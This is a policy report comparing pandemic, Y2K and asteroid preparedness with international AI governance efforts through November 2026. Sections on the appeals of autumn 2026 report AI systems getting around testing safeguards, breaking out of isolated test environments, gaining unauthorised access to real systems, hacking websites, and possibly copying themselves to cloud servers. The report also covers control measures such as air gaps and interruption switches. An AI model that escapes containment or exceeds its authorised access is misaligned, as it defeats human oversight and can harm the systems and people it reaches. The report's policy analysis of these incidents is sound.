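The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes over different periods. Together they give little support to the early claim that well-prepared countries did worse, and some support to the view that preparation helped modestly. None can prove that preparation caused better outcomes, since countries that score well differ from the rest in many other ways. A modest average benefit also does not mean the ranking was right about the countries at the top. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied in 2020 that the American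 profile had always contained significant gaps. It did, but anyone who read only the ranking would have missed them.

### Planning for the wrong disease

According to Hallett, Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planners assumed that a new influenza would spread too fast to stop, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. Cygnus followed the same logic and started in week seven, after the period when testing, tracing and quarantine might have slowed the virus. In the ministerial statement of October 2020, the government conceded that the exercise was not designed to find ways of preventing widespread transmission.

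Planning first for influenza was reasonable, since it had caused four pandemics in a century, but it was a mistake to assume that outbreaks of other diseases would be small. Britain's 2017 public risk register put the worst case for a new infectious disease other than influenza at several thousand patients and up to 100 deaths.

In 2016 the Department of Health commissioned an exercise on MERS because the Chief Medical Officer was worried about a large outbreak in England (Public Health England, 2016). Participants asked for a way to collect data on patients' contacts and for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. Four years later Britain still had no national system for tracing contacts. South Korea, which had lost 38 people to MERS in 2015, changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it kept its first wave of COVID-19 small.

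Choosing the right kind of virus would not have been enough, though. Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic a few weeks before COVID-19 appeared, and it changed very little.

### Measuring plans instead of performance

The United States scored 100 for its laboratory system in the 2019 index. In February 2020, the first test kits from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proved faulty, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. The quality of a country's laboratories does not show how quickly its agencies will recover from a mistake.

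GHS Index's *United States* also gave the country 100 for response planning and 0 for exercising its plans. The zero should have worried readers, but it was unreliable too. In 2019 the US health department had led Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a hypothetical influenza pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. The index relied on public information, and the draft report on the exercises, which described confusion over who was in charge, was not public. An index of readiness for AI emergencies built from published strategies would have the same weakness.

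British officials had a similar problem when they assessed their own work. The 2020 stocktake lists the lesson on expanding hospital capacity as complete. But the completed work was largely two unpublished briefing papers, and the health service was still writing the guidance that hospitals would use.

### Recommendations without money or an owner

The stocktake lists "All" as the owner of the Cygnus lesson on putting national plans into practice locally, so a minister would have had no particular person to ask why the work was unfinished. The Readiness Board also had no staff of its own that it could keep when the government needed people for Brexit, although, according to the stocktake, the Brexit work also improved departments' ability to move people around in a crisis.

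Delay also affected supplies. In June 2019 scientific advisers recommended adding gowns to Britain's pandemic stockpile, but it contained none when the pandemic began. Hallett observes that politicians are tempted to spend on immediate problems, because preparation costs money and the emergency may never come. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had tried to counter this by setting deadlines, but it had no budget or authority, so nobody had to meet them.

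### Leaders who did not use what they had

A government can also have a plan and not follow it. In 2016 the US National Security Council staff wrote a 69-page playbook on how the White House should respond to a dangerous new disease, with questions to ask and decisions to make at each stage. The next administration did not follow it in early 2020. Its officials said newer plans had replaced the playbook. That may be true, but the White House was slow to do several things the playbook recommended, such as securing protective equipment.

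The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, found that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale and urgency of the threat in early 2020, according to NEN's *COVID verdict*. It attributed this partly to misleading assurances from the health department and to the general belief that the country was well prepared, so Britain's good reputation itself did some harm. The report also cited modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That number depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but if it is even roughly right, the week's delay caused more deaths than most gaps in the plans could have.

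### What governments changed afterwards

WHO began revising the Joint External Evaluation in early 2021 and published a third edition in 2022. The new edition gave financing its own technical area instead of grouping it with legislation, and merged emergency planning and emergency operations centres into one area, according to MEDBOX's *Joint External Evaluation Tool*. The financing change responds to the problem of recommendations without money, as does the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022 to give poorer countries grants for preparedness.

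The evaluation still mostly measures what a country has in place. The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed a more direct test in 2021, timing the response to real outbreaks. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more, and complete its first response within another seven. Small outbreaks are common enough to give most countries regular practice, as earthquakes did for the seismologists.

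The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body for preparedness. The government accepted the need for more exercises, and in the autumn of 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far.

International rules have moved more slowly. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but its most disputed part, a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, still needs an annex to set out the details. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, which announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, took no part in the final negotiations.

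Countries with an outbreak are supposed to send samples and genetic sequences quickly to a common system. In return, participating manufacturers should give WHO access to about 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and medicines as they make them, at least half of it free. Developing countries want everyone who uses the system to sign an enforceable contract. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group repeated this demand in September 2026. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times) reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Open access helps scientists work fast, but WHO could hardly collect vaccines from a company without knowing that the company had used the data.

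The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and governments gave them until the World Health Assembly of May 2027, more than seven years after the virus began to spread. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, and WHO's members said they had made significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that three more rounds will follow in January, February and March.

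## How did governments prepare for the year 2000 computer fault and for asteroid impacts?

Governments cooperated unusually well on the year 2000 computer fault and on asteroid impacts, partly because they organised the work sensibly and partly because there was less to disagree about. Officials knew the exact minute the computer fault would begin, and astronomers who find a threatening asteroid can often say years ahead which day it might strike, whereas nobody planning for a pandemic in 2019 could say when it would begin.

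### A deadline nobody could move

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so 1999 became 99. On 1 January 2000, a program might treat 00 as 1900 or as an error, and then give wrong results or stop.

Every company and ministry had to repair its own computers, but a bank that had done so still depended on foreign banks, phone networks and suppliers. On 7 December 1998, the UN General Assembly called for action "well in advance of the inflexible date of 31 December 1999" (United Nations, 1998). Four days later, officials in charge of the year 2000 (Y2K) problem from more than 120 countries met in New York. Ahmad Kamal, the Pakistani diplomat who chaired the meeting, warned that the world was far from ready. He told the officials to fix as much as possible by the deadline and to plan for what might still go wrong (United Nations, 1998).

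The coordinators wanted a central body, and in February 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington to limit the effects of the fault by supporting national programmes. The World Bank paid for it, and several governments contributed in kind. It worked under UN auspices but was not an official part of the UN or the Bank. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) said this gave it access to governments without the delays of formal status. It also concluded that such a body need not be large. It planned to close on 1 March 2000, two months after the deadline.

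The Center sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, and it counted 45 conferences in eight regions among its efforts. Koskinen, who led the American effort, said in *Koskinen Remarks to APEC Y2K Symposium* that the World Bank helped coordinators attend. When the coordinators met again at the UN in June 1999, they gave their readiness reports in private so they could be frank (United Nations, *Second Global Meeting of National Y2K Coordinators Begins at Headquarters*, 1999). By then a volunteer corps of experts was helping 18 countries (United Nations, 1999).

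The Center found that national coordinators almost always predicted their own country's results better than outsiders did. This is surprising because officials in the pandemic reviews had overrated their own progress. The deadline probably explains the difference, since a coordinator who exaggerated would be found out within months, whereas a health official may have retired before the next outbreak. But the Center was praising its own network. Almost every country also had few problems, so anyone who predicted few would have looked accurate.

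Over New Year, 159 countries reported their status before and after midnight. *Website to detail world’s progress into Year 2000* describes the plan to collect the reports in a standard format and publish them on a website. New Zealand would enter the new year 13 hours before Britain, so a failure there could serve as a warning. Donor governments, the UN's emergency coordinator and the World Bank stood ready to help any country that could not cope. In Colorado, Russian and American officers watched together for false missile warnings.

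### Was the effort worth the money?

Organisations around the world had numerous small faults, but none seriously disrupted essential services. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem included "Crisis Averted" in the title of its report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Critics doubted that the danger had been real. Companies had spent an estimated $200 billion, yet countries such as Italy and Russia, which had started late and spent relatively little, seemed to have done about as well as the United States.

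The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied that countries which relied more on computers spent more, and that some countries' costs were easier to see than others'. It compared 50 countries using an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems. Sweden scored highest, at $318, and Bulgaria lowest, at $2. The reply is weak, because the index already adjusts for Bulgaria having fewer systems, and Sweden's score is still more than 150 times Bulgaria's.

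The Center had a better argument about timing, which was that some countries spent little partly because others had already spent a lot. In 1996, repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected a shortage of programmers to push that above $4 by 1998, but automatic tools cut it to a few cents. Engineers also did not know at first which chips inside power stations, lifts and phone exchanges would misread the date. Early starters tested the equipment and found serious risks in only a small number of situations, so late starters could skip most of that work.

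Early starters also spent some of their money checking equipment that was safe. The Center acknowledged that in power and phone systems the fault often produced wrong management information without interrupting service. It was much more confident that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs. A few unrepaired faults did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

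The repairs probably prevented widespread damage to payments, payrolls and records, while the fear of long power cuts was exaggerated. Nobody can say how much less repair work would have been enough. A public record of the faults engineers found, and what each would have done, might have settled more of that question, but most private organisations kept those details to themselves for legal, security or commercial reasons.

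### From an astronauts' panel to the United Nations

The effort on asteroids began with the Association of Space Explorers, a private group of astronauts and cosmonauts. It discussed disaster preparation at its 2005 congress, after the Indian Ocean tsunami and Hurricane Katrina. It then gathered experts in science, law, diplomacy and disaster management, who held four workshops in 2007 and 2008, in France, Romania, Costa Rica and San Francisco, according to Schweickart (2009), in *Asteroid Threats*.

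Russell Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut who chaired the association's asteroid committee, explains in *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation* (2008) why governments needed to agree on a procedure before anyone found a dangerous asteroid. A spacecraft can deflect an asteroid by changing its speed slightly, but governments would typically have to authorise the mission 10 to 15 years before the impact. At that point astronomers would know only that the asteroid might hit somewhere along a long corridor across the Earth. Deflection moves the expected impact point along this corridor until it leaves the planet. If the mission failed halfway, the asteroid could hit a country that had not been in danger before. If governments had not already agreed how to choose the direction, they might argue until it was too late to deflect the asteroid.

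The panel proposed three bodies. One would find and track asteroids and issue warnings, and another would plan space missions. A third, made up of governments, would set the rules for deflection and make recommendations to the UN Security Council.

The Association already had observer status at the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, and in 2006 it joined the committee's Action Team on Near-Earth Objects. The team's task included finding gaps in existing work, so the panel's report went to people who had a reason to use it. In the United Nations' *Near-Earth objects, 2011-2012* (2011), the team proposed building the warning network by linking observatories and computing centres that already did much of the work. It asked countries to name who should receive warnings, and specified that the plan should place no financial obligations on the UN budget.

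The UN committee endorsed the recommendations in 2013, and the General Assembly welcomed them on 11 December. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) began work in 2014. NASA coordinates IAWN, and the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs SMPAG. Governments did not create the third body, so they still have no standing group to oversee a decision on deflecting an asteroid.

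### Three triggers

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a meeting, a warning or another response. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) lists three triggers for asteroids.

| Response | Size of object | Chance of impact | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | More than 10 metres | More than 1% | No limit |
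| Countries start to prepare on the ground | More than 20 metres | More than 10% | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts to plan possible space missions | More than 50 metres | More than 1% | Within 50 years |

If astronomers know only an object's brightness, they use that as a rough substitute for size. The two groups chose 1 per cent as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late, and because the public and governments can understand it. They set the 20-metre limit after an object about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and did a surprising amount of damage. Mission planning has the longest time limit because engineers may need decades to study and deflect an asteroid.

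### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed the Earth two days earlier. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan confirmed the detection within hours. Three centres, run by NASA, ESA and an Italian group, each calculated the asteroid's orbit and found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) describes in detail what followed, based on 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

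| Date | Chance of impact | Who did what |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Observatories reported positions to a central clearing house, and the three centres calculated the risk |
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | The three centres compared results and agreed that the asteroid had crossed the threshold |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notified the White House, the State Department, the Space Force and the US disaster agency |
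| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN sent a formal notice to SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs |
| 30 January | 1.3%, as in the notice | The UN office passed the notice on to member states |
| 5 February | About 1.9% | SMPAG decided that it was too early to recommend space missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaked while observers kept tracking the asteroid |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN sent an all-clear to SMPAG and the UN office |

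IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) was the first formal warning the network had issued outside an exercise. It put the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres and said its blast could cause damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. The notice warned that the probability of impact might rise to a couple of tens of per cent, although it would more likely fall below 1 per cent.

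The probability rose and then collapsed because of how astronomers calculate it. At first they know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a long line when it reaches the Earth's neighbourhood. Suppose the line is 1.3 million kilometres long and every point on it is equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide and covers 1 per cent of the line, so the chance of impact is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent, even though the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the line no longer crosses the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. By NASA's dates, the drop took two days, from the peak on 18 February to well below 1 per cent on 20 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives 21 February for the second date.

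IAWN's steering committee prepared for these changes at its meeting in Vienna on 4 February. It decided to send another formal notice if the chance of impact rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view around April (IAWN, 2025). Governments therefore did not get a new notice with every small change.

The mission planning trigger worked less automatically. The asteroid was probably about 60 metres wide, could hit in less than eight years, and had an impact probability above 1 per cent, so it met all three conditions. SMPAG still put off formal planning, because observers could keep collecting data until April or May and a short delay would do little harm. Borzych explains that the thresholds are guidance and not binding. In exercises, planners had usually started when the risk was much lower. The decision to wait turned out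 well, but it shows that a numerical trigger can guarantee a warning and still leave people to decide whether to act on it.

Borzych judges the response a success. NASA was reviewing an effort it had led, but the public record of the notices supports his judgment. He also finds weaknesses. Operators of the Goldstone radar in California might have ruled out the impact within days, but nobody alerted them before the asteroid moved out of range over the holidays. In January, wildfires forced most of NASA's orbit analysts to evacuate, and one analyst working from Idaho kept the American calculations going. The two European centres gave the network some backup in case he became unavailable.

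The episode tested only the warning system. NASA engineers worked out that a spacecraft could in theory leave in December 2025 to study the asteroid, but concluded that nobody could build and launch one that quickly with current technology. No country had to plan an evacuation. By June 2025 the estimated chance of an impact on the Moon had risen to 4.3 per cent, and IAWN had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts, even though such an impact might affect satellites.

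### What AI lacks

People preparing for the year 2000 fault knew its date, even if they disagreed about the damage it would do. For asteroids, three centres can check one another's impact probabilities using the same observations. AI has neither a known date nor a probability that rivals can check in this way, so proposed triggers for AI have to rely on less direct measures.

Governments also knew whom to contact. The number of countries with a Y2K coordinator in the network grew from roughly 120 to more than 170 in about a year, and the UN can send an asteroid warning to every member state through its delegations. No list of emergency contacts for AI covers most of the world. Governments could compile one without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and the Y2K effort suggests it need not take long.

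Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with. Countries gained no advantage from faults in each other's payroll software, and they have no commercial reason to keep an asteroid's orbit secret. The asteroid 2024 YR4 required governments to do little more than share information. Cooperation would be harder if they had to decide which way to push an asteroid, or whether to use a nuclear explosion to do it. With frontier AI, even sharing warnings is hard, because a detailed report on what a new model can do is useful to competitors and foreign armed forces.

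## What have international expert bodies on AI produced so far?

International bodies on AI have produced scientific reports faster than climate bodies did. Between September and November 2026, leaders and scientists also issued four appeals for tighter control of AI. Most of this work has not gone beyond stating findings or getting some governments to say they accept them. Governments have made the most progress in testing models, because several now have institutes with the staff and money to do it.

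In the oldest effort, a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, studied in 2020 where existing law left gaps on AI. Its work led to the Council's Framework Convention on AI in 2024. That took about four years, whereas the seismologists in Geneva worked for 20 years before governments adopted a test ban treaty. The convention binds the states that ratify it, unlike the reports and declarations that other bodies have produced since. But a state that ratifies the convention may still have no office able to carry out its requirements.

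### Bletchley and the International AI Safety Report

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegates from the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a short, legally non-binding text, *The Bletchley Declaration by countries attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to develop safety tests and expertise within governments.

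The summit became the first of a series. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists three aims for it: strengthening the science of frontier AI risk, giving leading companies a place to present and improve their safety plans, and building cooperation on risks that cross borders. The first aim led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead.

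Bengio's team had an interim version ready for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, about six months after Bletchley. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published short updates in October and November 2025, because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up. By comparison, the IPCC took two years to produce its first report.

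Governments nominate the report's advisers, but the writers control the text, so governments cannot delay it as they can an IPCC summary. However, nominating an adviser does not commit a government to anything, so it can easily disown the report.

Governments did more about testing. At Bletchley, Britain announced an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to examine frontier models. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and in 2024 the two formed an international network with others, not including China. Members have jointly tested some of the same models to compare methods, much as the seismologists compared their readings of the same earthquakes. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023, so the summit was only partly responsible for it. The institute has experts and a budget, but it tests models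 by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access.

In Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their frontier models. These plans were voluntary, and each company set its own limits.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN separately convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from 2023 to 2024. Its proposals included a scientific panel and a dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. Both now exist, and the General Assembly provided for them in resolution 79/325. Few commissions' proposals become working bodies so soon. It probably helped that these two required little of governments, which can read a panel's report and attend a dialogue without changing any law.

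The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region of the world. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio therefore leads both of the main international assessments of AI. This makes it easier to avoid contradictions between them, but it also makes them less independent of each other than they might seem.

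The panel covers more ground than the *International AI Safety Report*, which concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI. Its preliminary report has seven subjects:

- trends in AI research;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- effects on the economy;
- security and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, individual wellbeing and child safety;
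- how governments and companies manage AI and make it reliable.

This range gives more countries a reason to read the report, since many health and education ministries have more immediate questions about AI than how to handle an escaped model. It also means that 40 people have to cover many subjects, so they may have less time for the question any one ministry most needs answered.

The panel released the preliminary report on Wednesday 1 July 2026 and warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Governments met in Geneva the following Monday to discuss it. Unless officials had seen the report in advance, they had two full working days and a weekend to read it. The panel published the summary in the UN's six official languages and the full report in English and French.

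The UN calls this initial work and expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's next annual report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Between reports, the panel issues short briefs on fast-moving subjects, which should help with the problem that led Bengio's other team to publish updates. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that the first brief came out on 21 September 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the occasion to encourage outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the panel. The panel needs knowledge from inside companies, as the ozone panels did.

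### The Geneva dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July. More than 30 of the panel's 40 members were due to attend, so delegates could question the people who wrote the report. *‘The science is here’*, UN News' account of the report's launch, quotes Guterres telling governments not to wait.

The clearest achievement was attendance. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. He presumably meant international debates, and he was speaking about his own organisation's event. But only 28 countries attended the Bletchley summit, and many others had good reason to feel that richer states were deciding how to handle AI without them. A meeting that includes them has a better claim to legitimacy, whether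 or not it changes what they do.

Some people had wanted the dialogue to deliver more. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a Global AI Governance Roadmap. Regulators and the scientific panel would together develop one of its annexes, a common framework for testing frontier models. The framework would include shared categories of risk, thresholds at which developers must disclose information, and basic rules on transparency. Four months after the Geneva meeting, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a similar framework.

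### The Norwegian-Finnish call

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long. The signatories say that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they make three requests.

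Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

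That last idea is in effect a trigger for an emergency meeting, but it lacks the numbers that the asteroid groups attached to theirs. The call's signatories have not said which capabilities would trigger a meeting, how to measure them or who would decide that a model had reached them.

Twenty-two people initially signed the call for global oversight of frontier AI models, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and that the call is not binding and creates no agency. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

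The group is broad, but the absence of the two most important countries, the United States and China, is hard to make up for. Their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to UN News's coverage of the panel's report. The thirty-two governments can demand independent tests of a model before companies sell it in their countries, but they cannot inspect one that a company in California or Hangzhou uses only internally.

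### The October scientists' letter

In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI models. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, were among them. The Russian news report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* describes three practical measures that they want:

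- physical isolation of potentially dangerous models from outside networks during tests, known as an air gap;
- independent oversight of those tests;
- a register of significant cybersecurity incidents, which would become public over time.

The letter was a response to cases in which models had broken out of isolated test environments. One case involved an OpenAI model and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scientists asked developers to introduce strict isolation immediately rather than wait for governments to agree on formal rules. Nearly a month earlier, several leading companies had accepted voluntary safety commitments at the White House, but the commitments were unenforceable, and the scientists thought voluntary measures were not enough.

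Hinton and Bengio's first request resembles the one Berg and colleagues made in 1974, because it covers a defined activity and those responsible could act on it at once. But Hinton and Bengio do not run frontier AI companies, and they have no funder like NIH to make the request compulsory.

Reactions to the letter were mixed. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, said the EU's AI Act already provided enough protection. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who did not sign, called the incidents engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat to humanity. He may be right, but a run of engineering failures is a good reason to want better isolation during tests, which is most of what the letter asks for in practice. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was meanwhile discussing an international technology stability board.

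### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about 50 participants, in person and by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a statement from Macron's office, they included leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone. The US treasury secretary, Bengio and executives from seven AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also took part. The meeting followed up on talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, and it ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

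Many of the governments that took part did not sign at first. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) takes its list of first signatories from a Canadian government statement. The list includes the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and the heads of ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). It also includes four non-governmental organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first supporters, but Japan is not on the Canadian list.

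The promises are more specific than those in the Norwegian-Finnish call, and they separate what companies would do from what governments would do.

| Who promised | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Developers of advanced models | To tell the public what their models can do and what risks they know of; to let qualified independent experts evaluate them; to have ways of interrupting a model; to strengthen internal oversight |
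| Governments | To open confidential channels for whistleblowers; to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders |
| Governments, developers and researchers together | To set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks; to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository; to strengthen early warning and reporting of serious incidents; to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation |

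The evaluations would focus on malicious use in cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on people losing control of AI systems. Signatories plan to use the work of the existing network of testing institutes, so they don't have to create a new body for that part.

The promise to be able to interrupt a model would help in an emergency mainly while the model is running on its developer's own machines. If the model has copied itself to a cloud provider's computers, the provider has to act. Microsoft is both a developer and one of the largest cloud providers, so its signature could be useful in that case, although the reported promise covers only developers.

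Macron's office described the Call as the first text to combine companies' commitments with a coordinated international response. The 2024 Seoul commitments already included more companies, so the Call is new mostly because governments and companies promise related things in the same document. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta, both of which had joined the Seoul commitments.

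Support grew quickly after that. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) put the total at 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

The Call is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The Asilomar rules partly support his view, because NIH could enforce them through its grants. Macron seems to want similar leverage. He has argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. This is only a suggestion so far, and France would probably need the rest of the EU to carry it out.

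### Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, explained its origins on the podcast *Global Dispatches*. He cited recent incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites, and said that 135 countries had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 the year before and three in 2017. He also argued that discussions of AI safety paid too much attention to a few American and Chinese laboratories, since risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or without understanding local conditions.

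The hosts never planned to negotiate a text, and they excluded military uses of AI. Ministers from Norway and Finland were due to attend, along with company executives, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. The organisers also expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. Reports of attendance range from about 150 participants to more than 250.

There were two roundtables, one on evaluating models, learning from incidents and preparing for emergencies, and one on access to AI, including for speakers of less common languages. Access was on the agenda because many developing countries worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers.

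At the close, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX quotes him as saying that the call from Bridgetown was for states to "begin discussions" on it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop it within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight. The deadline matters because it gives others a date by which to check whether governments have developed the framework, rather than only begun discussing it.

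Gill said that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. He told Goldberg that it could include common terms, comparable evaluations, shared lessons from serious incidents and near misses, and safeguards that outsiders can verify. It would also indicate what each country needs to test models itself. Such a framework is a realistic place to start, because countries that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI could still use the same form to report an incident. But if every country can adapt it to its own choices, it may require very little of any of them.

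The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in developing countries' AI capacity. Participants suggested that countries in a region could share a pool of specialised AI processors. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with about $3 billion in initial pledges. According to Berliner Zeitung, the hosts' declaration is a political appeal with no firm funding, and it names no donors for the fund.

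Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have an emergency switch. She wanted the right to switch off a system to be a condition of buying it. A small country might obtain that right much sooner by contract than by treaty, especially if several buyers insisted on it together. But the contract would cover only the systems the country had bought, and an agent that hacks a bank may well belong to someone else.

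By the end of the summit, no one had presented evidence that Washington or Beijing supported the proposed framework, and Berliner Zeitung said it was unclear who would join. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after making his appeal, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. Governments have several chances to take it up in 2027: the second UN dialogue in New York in May, a summit on AI in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December, which falls after the one-year deadline.

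### How far the work has got

The four appeals of autumn 2026 overlap a great deal, and their supporters all want independent evaluation of powerful models and some way of sharing information about serious incidents. This suggests that governments and scientists outside the United States and China broadly agree on what is missing, and that a fifth appeal would add little. None of the four assigns a named office to receive the first incident report and act on it.

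The table shows how far each result has progressed through five stages: finding, acceptance, responsibility, resources and test. A body that only advises has not failed if it stops at a finding, because its mandate requires nothing more.

| Body or appeal | What it has produced | Furthest step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe committee | A study of legal gaps in 2020, which led to a treaty in 2024 | Acceptance, as binding law for states that ratify |
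| Bletchley summit and the testing institutes | A declaration, a network of institutes, and tests of frontier models | Resources, but for testing only and usually with the developer's consent |
| *International AI Safety Report* | An interim report in 2024, full editions in 2025 and 2026, and two updates | Finding |
| UN High-level Advisory Body | Proposals for a scientific panel and a dialogue | Responsibility, since both bodies now exist |
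| UN scientific panel | A preliminary report and a first thematic brief, with a full report due in 2027 | Finding |
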